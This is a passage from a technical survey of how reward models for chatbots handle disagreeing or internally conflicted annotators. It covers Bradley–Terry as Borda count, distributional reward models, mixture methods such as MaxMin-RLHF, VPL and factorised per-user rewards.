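The proof depends on what happens when the training loss reaches its minimum. At that point, for every reply, the number of wins that the model predicts against all rivals equals the number of wins in the data. If the prediction were too low, raising that reply's score would reduce the loss. A reply with a higher score also has more predicted wins, because it has a better chance against every rival. So the order of the scores must match the order of the win totals. (The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any reply any score, and annotators who compare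 every pair equally often.)

This has an odd effect on the replies to the worried brother. In both the divided and the conflicted crowd, A beats B half the time, A+ beats B about 62% of the time, and A+ always beats A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, A+ wins 81% of its comparisons, B wins 44% and A wins 25%. B therefore ranks well above A, although the two are tied head to head. The fitted scores are about 1.18 for A+, 0 for B and −0.60 for A, which implies that B beats A 65% of the time. A falls behind B only because the data include A+, a near-copy of A that always beats it.

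A can rank below B even if a majority prefers it. If A's candour were 9.1 instead of 9, 52% of people would prefer it to B and its average score would be higher than B's, but B would still rank above it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that there are cases where the majority agrees with the average utility on every pair and the trained model's ranking still differs from both. They also note that Borda count can give voters a reason to lie. An annotator who favours B can help it by claiming to prefer A to A+, since that takes a win from A+, B's main rival.

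The theorem covers both the divided crowd, where the hidden context is who answered, and the conflicted crowd, where it is the weight that a person happened to draw for that question. Training a reward model on one conflicted person's labels therefore amounts to taking a vote among the weights that this person considers permissible, whether or not they would want to settle the matter that way.

Borda count also depends little on how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose that 60% of a different group prefer A by 1 unit of reward and 40% prefer B by 10. If everyone always picks the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. But B's average reward is 3.4 units higher, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. No algorithm could discover this from the labels, which would be the same if the majority preferred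 A by 10 units and the minority preferred B by 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context don't always determine which option has the higher average utility.

Mistakes can carry some information about strength of preference. If both groups choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the lukewarm majority picks A only 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 44% of comparisons and B comes out ahead. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that this help is limited. With a lukewarm majority of 70%, A wins 51% of comparisons however strongly the minority prefers B, because people who already pick B every time cannot pick it more often. The paper also shows that, for normally distributed data, the standard method averages people's preferences but gives more weight to hesitant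 annotators, whose choices vary more, than to those who are sure.

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with one that records only whether the model ranks each pair as the annotator did. On a panel of simulated people modelled on real users, the reward model then disagreed with the population's average preference 8% of the time, down from 12%. Their guarantee assumes that individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. This assumption fails for the crowd in which 40% prefer B by 10, since the majority is 4.4 units from the average and the minority 6.6. With noiseless choices, their method would still pick A, even though the average preference favours B.

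It isn't obvious that a reward model should reflect strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme utilities, which hurts the students who need the grant, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up rewards across people also requires measuring their satisfaction on a common scale, which some economists reject. A developer could reasonably choose Borda count, but most have adopted it without deliberately choosing it.

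### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of scores for each reply instead of one number, a method they call distributional preference learning. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply. To predict a comparison, it treats the two scores as independent draws from normal distributions:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

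Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, "categorical" version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. In both versions, the spread is meant to show how much a reply's score varies with the hidden context, so it need not shrink with more data.

They tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful and honest of two chatbot replies, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers pooled the two halves and did not give the reward model the instruction behind each comparison. They measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also measured how often its scores matched annotators' choices of the more helpful reply to a harmless prompt.

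| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

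The cautious versions rank replies by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. A reply that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range of predicted scores, so its 1st percentile is low. The cautious categorical model has about half the jailbreak rate of the single-score model trained on the same labels, but is two points less accurate. All of the improvement comes from the cautious ranking, since both distributional models do worse on jailbreaks than the single-score model without it.

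Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the spread to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains. Their measure, r², is the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves explain. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Pooling the two objectives lowered r² in both models, as it should. But the mean-and-variance model scored 0.53 on the pooled labels, and the categorical model scored the same on harmlessness labels alone, so a developer can't conclude much from r² without a comparable dataset.

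In this experiment, the hidden context was the rater's objective, not the rater's identity. One person could have followed both instructions and produced the same conflict between labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues count differences between annotators, competing objectives, information that only the annotator has, and irrationality as forms of hidden context. This breadth helps in finding risky replies, because nobody needs to have recorded what caused the disagreement. But a wide spread may come from people who want different things, from one person who wants two things, or from a rater who was tired.

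The mean-and-variance model can even assign the spread to the wrong reply. It fits the labels from both crowds perfectly if A and A+ have no spread, A+ scores slightly higher than A, and B varies a great deal. A developer would conclude that only B, the gentle reply, was divisive. But as the weight on candour goes from 0.4 to 0.6, A's score moves by 1.2 points and B's by only 0.8. This error arises because the model draws each reply's score independently, whereas a person who rates A highly for its candour will also rate A+ highly and B less so. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* makes a related objection.

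The 2024 paper points out that such models average over the hidden context separately for each reply, and so lose the information that many labels come from the same annotator.

### What annotators disagree about

Most research on plural preferences has simulated disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, instead examined two datasets of human judgments about replies to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could mark a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, and left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2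 diverged.

To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
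| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One way of refusing or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve individual predilections and not mistakes by annotators. This is good evidence against treating every minority label as noise, but weaker evidence that annotators hold different values. Length and layout account for much of the disagreement, and few people would count either as an ultimate value. Annotators with the same preferences can also disagree when a task is underspecified, because they may read the request differently. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database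 server, one reply described such a server and the other began to act as one.

The researchers also assigned the causes themselves by reading the replies. They used the label "verbosity" when two replies differed in length in a way that could divide people. An annotator who wants both a thorough answer and a quick one, and hesitates before picking the long reply, adds to the same 38%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these datasets and tested each on 500 unseen pairs of replies. A good model would predict a large gap between the two replies' scores when annotators agree and a small one when they disagree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average scores put the preferred reply 1.57 points ahead when annotators agreed. The gap was nearly as large, at 1.34 points, when annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, and it was 0.86 points when most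 annotators called the pair a tie.

Their remedy is a distributional model. Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, it allows the scores of the two replies to be correlated during training, and it learns from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. To test it, they measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree, which guessing would get right half the time.

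| Reward model | Picks preferred reply, MultiPref | Detects divergence, MultiPref | Picks preferred reply, HelpSteer2 | Detects divergence, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and variance | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
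| Zhang and colleagues' five-way classifier | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new models detect divergence without losing much accuracy, which the older distributional model could not do on these data. The best result, 0.648, is modest but may be enough to flag pairs for a person to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a benchmark of chatbot quality. On 21 of them, some replies complied and others refused, and the benchmark's automatic judge favoured compliance every time.

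### Sorting annotators into types

A spread of scores shows that a reply is contested, but not which judgments tend to occur together. Mixture models are designed to recover these patterns by assuming a small number of hidden types, each with its own reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to use more than one reward function by proving that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. Each person's preferences can therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly even when the population's combined preferences do not.

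The best-known example is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, designed to protect minorities. The developer chooses a number of types, say two, and starts with a rough reward model for each. Training then alternates between two steps, in a procedure called expectation–maximisation:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable their choices are under each reward model, and assign the annotator to the type that makes those choices most probable.
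2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it.

The developer repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires knowing which labels came from the same person, but not who that person is. The developer then trains the language model. In each round, the algorithm finds the type whose expected reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model to raise it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Chakraborty and colleagues take this rule from the egalitarian idea that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

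In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

Their main experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with opposing preferences. Thirty simulated users of each type supplied the training comparisons, and the algorithm sorted all the users into the correct groups by its fourth round. The researchers also trained single reward models on both groups together, varying the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal in size, a single model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing.

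Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the finished language models with the original Tulu2, again with GPT-4 as judge. On the first of three datasets, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Training on one reward with a ten-to-one majority gave 55.1% and 45.1%. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because its own reward models were trained on equal groups. A single reward trained on equal groups gave 56% and 52%, so a fairer estimate of the benefit to the second group is eight percentage points. On the other two datasets, it was two or three. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could be chance, but the second group did better with MaxMin-RLHF on all three datasets. The experiment also tests only the easiest case for the method, with exactly two types of annotator and every annotator firmly in one of them.

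The rule about the worst-off type has a less obvious weakness. Adding a constant to all of one type's scores changes none of the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, so nobody can tell from the labels which type is worse off. The following example ignores the penalty for straying from the original model. In the crowd where the majority prefers A by 1 and the minority prefers B by 10, if each type gives its less preferred reply a score of 0, the worst-off type does best when the language model answers A about 91% of the time. Adding 10 to all of the majority's scores leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, but under the rule the language model should then always answer B.

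Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a criterion that avoids this problem. They minimise the largest regret of any type, where regret is the reward a type loses compared with a language model trained for that type alone. Adding a constant to a type's scores doesn't change its regret, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the majority loses at most 1 and the minority at most 10, so the language model should answer B about 91% of the time. The criterion still requires comparing the size of a unit of reward between types.

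Their method also lets an annotator belong partly to several types. Someone whose choices fit one type only slightly better than another might count 60% towards the first and 40% towards the second, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would place them entirely in the first. Their method trains one language model per type directly on the comparisons, without separate reward models.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, whose answers followed opinion polls in those countries. The highest regret for any country fell from 3.18 with ordinary training to 1.73. But sorting users into types did little to improve accuracy. The best model for each country predicted about 73% of its users' choices on average, the same as a single model trained on all users.

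Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, improve on MaxMin-RLHF's mixture in a different way, by letting the mix of types depend on the prompt. A question about physics might draw mainly on one reward function and a request for a joke on another. A second stage then adjusts the mix with a few examples of what a user says they want. On a test set with nine criteria, such as clarity and humour, the full method reached 82% accuracy on average, against 78% for a fixed mixture and 66% for a single reward. On HelpSteer2 the gap was smaller, with 78% against 76% for both alternatives. (*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) also lets the mixture vary with the prompt.)

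In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues drew conflicting labels from different rating criteria, not from different groups of people, although they call the types "latent subpopulations". They took pairs of replies that raters had scored on several criteria and turned each criterion into a separate label. If one reply scored higher for correctness and the other for complexity, the same pair could enter the data with opposite labels. They dropped pairs on which every criterion agreed and pooled the rest. As expected, the types then specialised in different criteria. A single careful rater who noticed each reply's strengths and weaknesses could have produced all of the conflicting labels.

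### The two crowds as two types

Suppose each annotator judges five pairs of replies with the same scores as A and B, and a developer uses MaxMin-RLHF's method to fit two types. In the divided crowd, everyone with a weight above 0.5 picks the candid reply in all five pairs, and everyone below 0.5 picks the gentle one. The annotators split into two halves, with average weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and each type represents a group of people.

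The groups are still rather artificial. Someone at 0.51 is closer to someone at 0.49 than to someone at 0.6, but is assigned the same type as the person at 0.6. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences probably vary continuously, but defend types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. Some other methods give each user a position on a continuous scale. Others, such as the one in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), learn shared directions along which preferences vary.

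Everyone in the conflicted crowd is alike, and each choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Some people will pick the candid reply four or five times by luck. MaxMin-RLHF's method can put everyone with at least three candid choices into one type and everyone else into another. The first type will have picked the candid reply 69% of the time, and the second 31%. The developer appears to have found two camps, but both will pick the candid reply about half the time on the next five pairs.

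Assigning each person partly to each type avoids the mistake of splitting them into two camps. With enough annotators, the best fit makes the two types identical, and each gives A and B the same score. But equal scores describe people who are indifferent between A and B, and these people are torn, so the model does not represent their conflict.

A developer could also assign each comparison to a type separately, as Shen and colleagues do. In the conflicted crowd, a type could then stand for a way of weighing candour against kindness that the same person uses on one occasion and not on the next. That is closer to the truth about these annotators. But the labels from the divided crowd would produce the same types, where they would stand for different people, and the fitted model would look the same in both cases. (Fitting a mixture to a single person on purpose is a separate proposal.)

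It matters what the types represent if the developer optimises for the worst-off one. Suppose a compromise reply, C, scores 6.5 for candour and 5.5 for kindness. A type with a weight of 0.45 on candour gives A 5.7, B 6.2 and C 5.95. A type with a weight of 0.55 gives A 6.3, B 5.8 and C 6.05. If these totals are comparable between types, C has the highest worst-case score, although neither type ranks it first. If the types are groups of people who must share one reply, C is a defensible choice because neither group gets its least preferred reply.

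If both weights belong to one conflicted person, there is no other party to compromise with. Choosing C imposes a cautious way of combining candour and kindness that this person may not accept. They might prefer to commit to one value and regret the loss of the other. Sartre's student, for example, would have gained little from spending part of the war with the Free French in England and the rest with his mother.

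*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that methods like MaxMin-RLHF assume people already know what they prefer in unfamiliar situations, an assumption that psychological research casts doubt on. It proposes a dialogue in which a language model helps each user turn their values into concrete preferences. This could help annotators who have not yet thought about how candid a chatbot should be with a frightened man, but those who have thought carefully and are still torn may have no further preference to report.

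## Reward models that learn each user's preferences

A developer can calculate rewards from a separate vector for each user instead of sorting people into a few types. This hidden vector, called a latent user variable, is inferred by the model from some of the user's choices and then determines the user's score for every possible reply.

### Variational Preference Learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), the best-known early method for learning each user's preferences. It is designed for users who are each consistent but want opposite things.

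VPL consists of an encoder and a reward model. The encoder takes several comparisons by the same user and returns a normal distribution over the hidden vector z, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The reward model takes a prompt, a reply and a value of z, and returns a score. Once z is fixed, the Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, with r(A, z) and r(B, z) as the two scores.

In the version for language models, z has 512 coordinates when the underlying model is GPT-2 and 1,024 when it is the larger Llama 2. The coordinates have no names. Developers only need to know which comparisons came from the same person, and don't have to describe that person.

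Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the observed choices, averaged over every value that z might take. That average is too hard to compute, so VPL maximises a simpler quantity, which (when β is 1) is a lower bound on its logarithm:

E[log P(choice, given z)] − β × KL(q(z, given the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

In the first term, q is the encoder's distribution for this user. Training draws a z from q and checks how well the reward model then predicts the user's choices. The second term compares q with the prior, p(z), which describes a user about whom nothing is known. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term, weighted by β, therefore penalizes the encoder for treating a user as unusual, and training favors doing so only if the predictions improve enough to outweigh the penalty.

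A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed list. The encoder turns the answers into a distribution over z, and the reward model uses this distribution without further training. Poddar and colleagues also let the system choose the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

In the robot tasks, the rewards that VPL learned for different values of z also varied enormously in size. Comparisons do not show how large one person's rewards are relative to another's. To put the rewards on a common scale, Poddar and colleagues replaced each one with the average probability that the user would choose that option over the others. This average is the user's own Borda count and, like a Borda count for a crowd, it depends on which other options are in the data.

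VPL was tested on language with two datasets built from simulated users. In the first, Pets, two users both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs. The second uses scores from UltraFeedback, a large collection of chatbot replies rated on several qualities. Each simulated user ranks replies by only one quality. One version has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty. The other has four, adding users for truthfulness and following instructions. The table gives the share of choices that each GPT-2 reward model predicted correctly.

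| Reward model | Pets, cats against dogs | Pets, all pairs | Two users | Four users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 63.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional model | 70.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

With Llama 2, VPL reached 76.4% accuracy on the two-user test, against 47.2% for a single score. The gain is large, but the test is the worst case for a single score because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed. Any one ranking is therefore bound to be wrong about half the time.

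They also removed pairs on which users were indecisive. This is reasonable when testing whether a model can tell users apart, but it leaves out cases in which someone has no preference to learn. Each simulated user also cares about only one quality, so none has to trade one quality against another.

In a further test, the researchers flipped some of the answers users gave about themselves. VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the answers were wrong. When half were wrong, it did no better than a single score, because the answers then carried no information about the user. The conflicted annotators in the running example answer much like this on questions such as A against B, since they are as likely to choose one option as the other.

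For the UltraFeedback tests, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the second term. Without that term, training does not push the encoder toward a realistic spread, because one well-chosen z predicts the user's choices at least as well as a range of them. The 74.8% is good evidence that VPL can separate two types of user, but it does not support the idea that the variance of z measures how uncertain the model should be.

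### When the model ignores the hidden vector

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can stop using z. They trained it on newer Llama 3 models with three small but positive values of β. With four types of user, it predicted about 57% of choices correctly at every setting, the same as a single score. The encoder returned practically the same distribution for every user, a failure called posterior collapse that was already known from other models with hidden variables.

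Kim and Kim suggest two causes. A person's choices between long, varied texts are hard to compress into one vector, so z is unreliable during training and the reward model learns not to use it. The reward model can also predict many choices from the prompt and reply alone. Once the reward model stops using z, the encoder can reduce its penalty to zero by returning the prior for every user.

To prevent this collapse, Kim and Kim take a user's comparisons, reverse every choice, and pass both sets through the encoder. In a working model, the mean of z changes sign and the variance stays the same, while in a collapsed model neither changes. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the two means towards opposite signs. They also change the shape of the distribution and how the reward model uses z. With four types of user, accuracy rose to about 62%.

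With two types, their method was only about one percentage point more accurate than a single score, at 63.3% against 62.3% on the smaller Llama model and 63.7% against 62.6% on the larger. At the same setting of β, around 90% of the coordinates of z in ordinary VPL varied between users, yet VPL was practically no more accurate than a single score, so a hidden vector can differ between users and still carry little useful information about their preferences.

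The 2024 results may still be correct, because the tests evidently differ. A single score was right 62% of the time on Kim and Kim's two-user test and 50% of the time on the original. But VPL appears fragile. Even on Pets, its accuracy fell from 99.7% with the smaller Llama model to 75.3% with the larger one.

*VISTA* (2026), a method for steering language models with values inferred from a few survey answers, treats collapse as a known limitation of VPL and uses the same trick with opposites. After the encoder makes its first estimate, VISTA also adjusts each user's vector for 100 steps to fit that user's answers. Its developers tune it on the difference between results with the right user's vector and results with shuffled vectors, which is a sensible safeguard because a model that ignores the user's vector would score zero.

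### Weighted sums of shared features

Several groups arrived at a simpler design at about the same time in early 2025. A user's reward is a weighted sum of features that all users share:

r(reply, user) = w₁ × feature₁(reply) + w₂ × feature₂(reply) + …

The running example has this form, with candour and kindness as the features. In practice, the reward model learns its features during training, and nobody names them in advance.

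Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train the features and the annotators' weights together, using labels that identify the annotator. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights by ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take the idea from recommender systems, which fill in a large table of users and items by assuming that a few underlying factors explain most of it. LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, as w and 1 − w do for candour and kindness.

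Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model did not have access to those features and had to learn its own. For 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of choices after seeing 10 comparisons from each. Two large language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same 10 examples in their prompts. The reward model adapted well after 30 comparisons, and further examples helped only slightly.

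On a reconstruction of VPL's UltraFeedback test, the simpler design scored 61.6%, compared with VPL's 61.5%. This one comparison provides no evidence that VPL's added complexity improves accuracy.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a similar benefit from little data. With fewer than 10 answers from a user, a factorised reward outperformed a single score for all users by 10–15% on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks preferred replies above rejected ones. Training a separate reward model for each user worked poorly because each model learned only from that user's answers. Using the factorised rewards to optimise replies raised the win rate by around 10% on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, and by over 25% on another dataset.

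The evidence from real people is more limited than these figures suggest. Barreto and colleagues had no large set of individual users to test on, so they used existing reward models as stand-ins, each trained on the judgments of many people. With 50 comparisons from each stand-in, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Real users may not provide that much data, since people in PRISM had an average of only 5.7 conversations. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that existing reward models fell well short on user-specific preferences and that increasing model size alone did not solve the problem. In one family, however, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 1.8-billion one on all three topics listed.

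Barreto and colleagues also prove an error bound that can guide data collection. With a fixed number of annotators, some error remains however many comparisons each one makes, because those annotators may not represent everybody else. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of annotators grows, and for a fixed budget of labels it is smallest when every label comes from a new person. Collecting labels this way helps a developer learn how preferences vary across a population. But with only one answer per person, the developer could not distinguish disagreement between people from conflicting values within each person.

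### Describing the user in words

Instead of using a hidden vector, a developer can put a written description of the user into the prompt. Sorensen used a language model to summarise raters' values in short texts, which kept over 70% of the predictive information in the examples they were based on. A text has a clear advantage over a vector of weights because it can record that someone is torn between honesty and kindness, though a reward model may not use that information sensibly.

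In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can follow descriptions of a user's values and style preferences. They built 18 value profiles from answers to the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries and asks about subjects such as religion, family and immigration. They combined each profile with 16 sets of preferences about length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, which gave 288 imaginary users. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies that took opposite sides on a survey question or differed in style, and six models had to pick the reply that suited the user. Altogether there were 165,888 comparisons.

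The best model chose correctly 42% of the time with no information about the user, just under 75% with the full profile of about 200 value statements, and over 99% with only the statements that mattered for the question. Ghate and colleagues conclude that models struggle to find the relevant parts of a profile. The comparison supports this, but the 99% partly reflects how they chose the conversations, because they kept only those on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when it saw just the relevant statements.

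Without a profile, the reward models leaned towards secular values and towards long, confident replies. When a user's values favoured one reply and their preferred style favoured the other, the models tended to choose the reply in the preferred style. Whether that is an error depends on which the user cares about more. Ghate and colleagues either tell the model which to put first or, if they give no instruction, count the reply that fits the user's values as correct. Every imaginary user therefore has a right answer to every question. A person who likes warmth and also values frankness could be unsure which reply to the worried brother suits them better, and EVALUESTEER cannot score that uncertainty.

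### What the methods learn about a torn user

Suppose a developer uses LoRe's design, and the two shared features are exactly candour and kindness. A conflicted user answers 30 questions, each a choice between two replies with the same scores as A and B. The Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the frank reply is 1 / (1 + e^−(10w − 5)) each time, and the best-fitting w makes this probability equal to the share of questions on which the user chose the frank reply. That share is typically about one half, so the estimated w is close to 0.5.

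At a weight of 0.5, A and B both score 6.0 and A+ scores 6.25. The fitted model therefore treats the user as indifferent between A and B, so any slight improvement to one of them would settle the choice, and it ranks A+ above B. The user doesn't actually prefer A+ to B, because B still scores higher at their permissible weights below 0.476.

By chance, about 29% of conflicted users would choose the frank reply 13 times or fewer. They would get a weight below 0.476 and a model that ranks B above A+, though nothing else distinguishes them from the other 71%. With 300 questions, the proportion falls to about 2%. More data makes the results more consistent, but the method then assigns nearly all conflicted users a preference for A+ that they do not have.

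The method makes a different mistake with someone whose weight on candour is firmly 0.45. They choose the gentle reply all 30 times, so the best-fitting weight is zero. A wider range of questions would correct this, because the person would choose the frank reply for some of them. But it would not reveal a conflicted user's true weight, because they don't have one. Bose and colleagues call the weights "inherent to the user" and worry that people may find it hard to specify them. Someone who is torn may find it hard because they have no exact weights to specify.

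A method with a distribution over z, such as VPL, does not avoid the problem. It could spread its estimate evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of committing to 0.5, which would match the user's range of permissible weights, but the two ranges mean different things. Each value of z gives every reply a number and so ranks all of them completely, which makes a distribution over z a distribution over complete rankings. The method might assign a 62% chance that the user prefers A+ to B and a 38% chance that they prefer B, but a conflicted user has neither preference.

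The difference shows as the user answers more questions. The standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.037 after 30 questions and about 0.012 after 300, which leaves little uncertainty around the model's estimate of 0.5. But the user may still regard any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as permissible, because answering questions has not resolved anything for them.

The uncertainty also does not affect which reply has the higher average score. When the reward is a weighted sum, a reply's average score over any distribution of weights equals its score at the average weight. If A and B tie on average, the average weight must be 0.5, and A+ must beat B by 0.25, whatever the distribution. A developer could instead rank one reply above another only if it scores higher at every plausible weight. This rule would reproduce the user's indecision at first, but it would stop doing so as data accumulated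 and the plausible weights narrowed around 0.5.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) come close to addressing conflicting values within one person. They contrast a user who always chooses the same style with one who chooses several, and argue that the estimate of the second user's preferences should be more uncertain. They attribute uncertainty in such estimates to both scarce data and diverse preferences, but represent the two with a single variance.

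The paper's own formula makes this difficult. The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution, and the formula combines these distributions by adding their precisions (a precision is one divided by a variance). If two comparisons each have a variance of 1, the combined variance is 1/2 whether the two means are both +1 or one is +1 and the other −1. Contradictory answers therefore move the estimate to the middle but leave it as certain as agreeing answers would, unless the encoder already gave those comparisons larger variances when it processed each one separately.

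Lee and colleagues also calculate a variance for each pair of replies, which is large when the features favour different replies and the user gives weight to both features. During training, comparisons with a large variance have less influence. For A against B, the variance is 25 at a weight of 0.5 and 24.75 at a weight of 0.45, so it is almost as large for a user who is firmly at 0.45 as for one who is torn. It reflects the conflict between candour and kindness in this pair of replies, which exists for anyone who cares about both.

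Kim and Kim's method of using opposites has a similar limitation. On questions like A against B, a conflicted user is as likely to give any set of answers as its exact reverse. If the encoder gives the two sets opposite means, the user's average position is zero. Zero is also the mean of the prior, which represents a user about whom nothing is known. A vector near zero could therefore belong to a user who is conflicted, moderate or yet to reveal anything.

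### Are useful predictions enough?

A developer may reply that a personalised reward model only has to predict which reply will serve a user well, without describing the user's mind. Barreto and colleagues make a similar case for personalisation. Suppose 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. A system that doesn't take the user into account can give everyone the majority's reply and disappoint 49% of users every time, or vary its replies and disappoint everyone about half the time. A system that first identifies the user can do better, and if it has accurate information about their preferences, it can never do worse on average.

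Without knowing the user, the best guess about whether they prefer A+ or B is right 62% of the time in both the divided and the conflicted crowd. In the divided crowd, knowing the user's weight raises this to 100%. In the conflicted crowd, it stays at 62% even when the user is known, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which weight the person happens to draw. Personalisation therefore doesn't improve accuracy for conflicted users, but it need not reduce it.

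It may not make their replies any worse, and for a single reply this defence succeeds. The chatbot has to send the worried brother something, and if he finds both A+ and B acceptable, he has little reason to complain about getting A+. The model will also never make the mistake of sending him A when A+ is available.

The case for using a learned ranking is weaker when the system relies on the same ranking repeatedly. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward model's score will favour the franker reply whenever frankness and gentleness conflict. A user who might have committed to gentleness, or who would rather decide afresh each time, never gets the chance. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a model could decline to answer when it cannot reduce its uncertainty about a user. That would not help here, because the model is already almost certain how the user weighs the two values.

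The defence fails when developers use individual models to make decisions for a group. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) recommend individual models partly for this purpose. They object that when developers pool everyone's feedback, they make a collective decision without anyone noticing, and can hide minority views. If developers model each person first, they can make the trade-offs between people openly.

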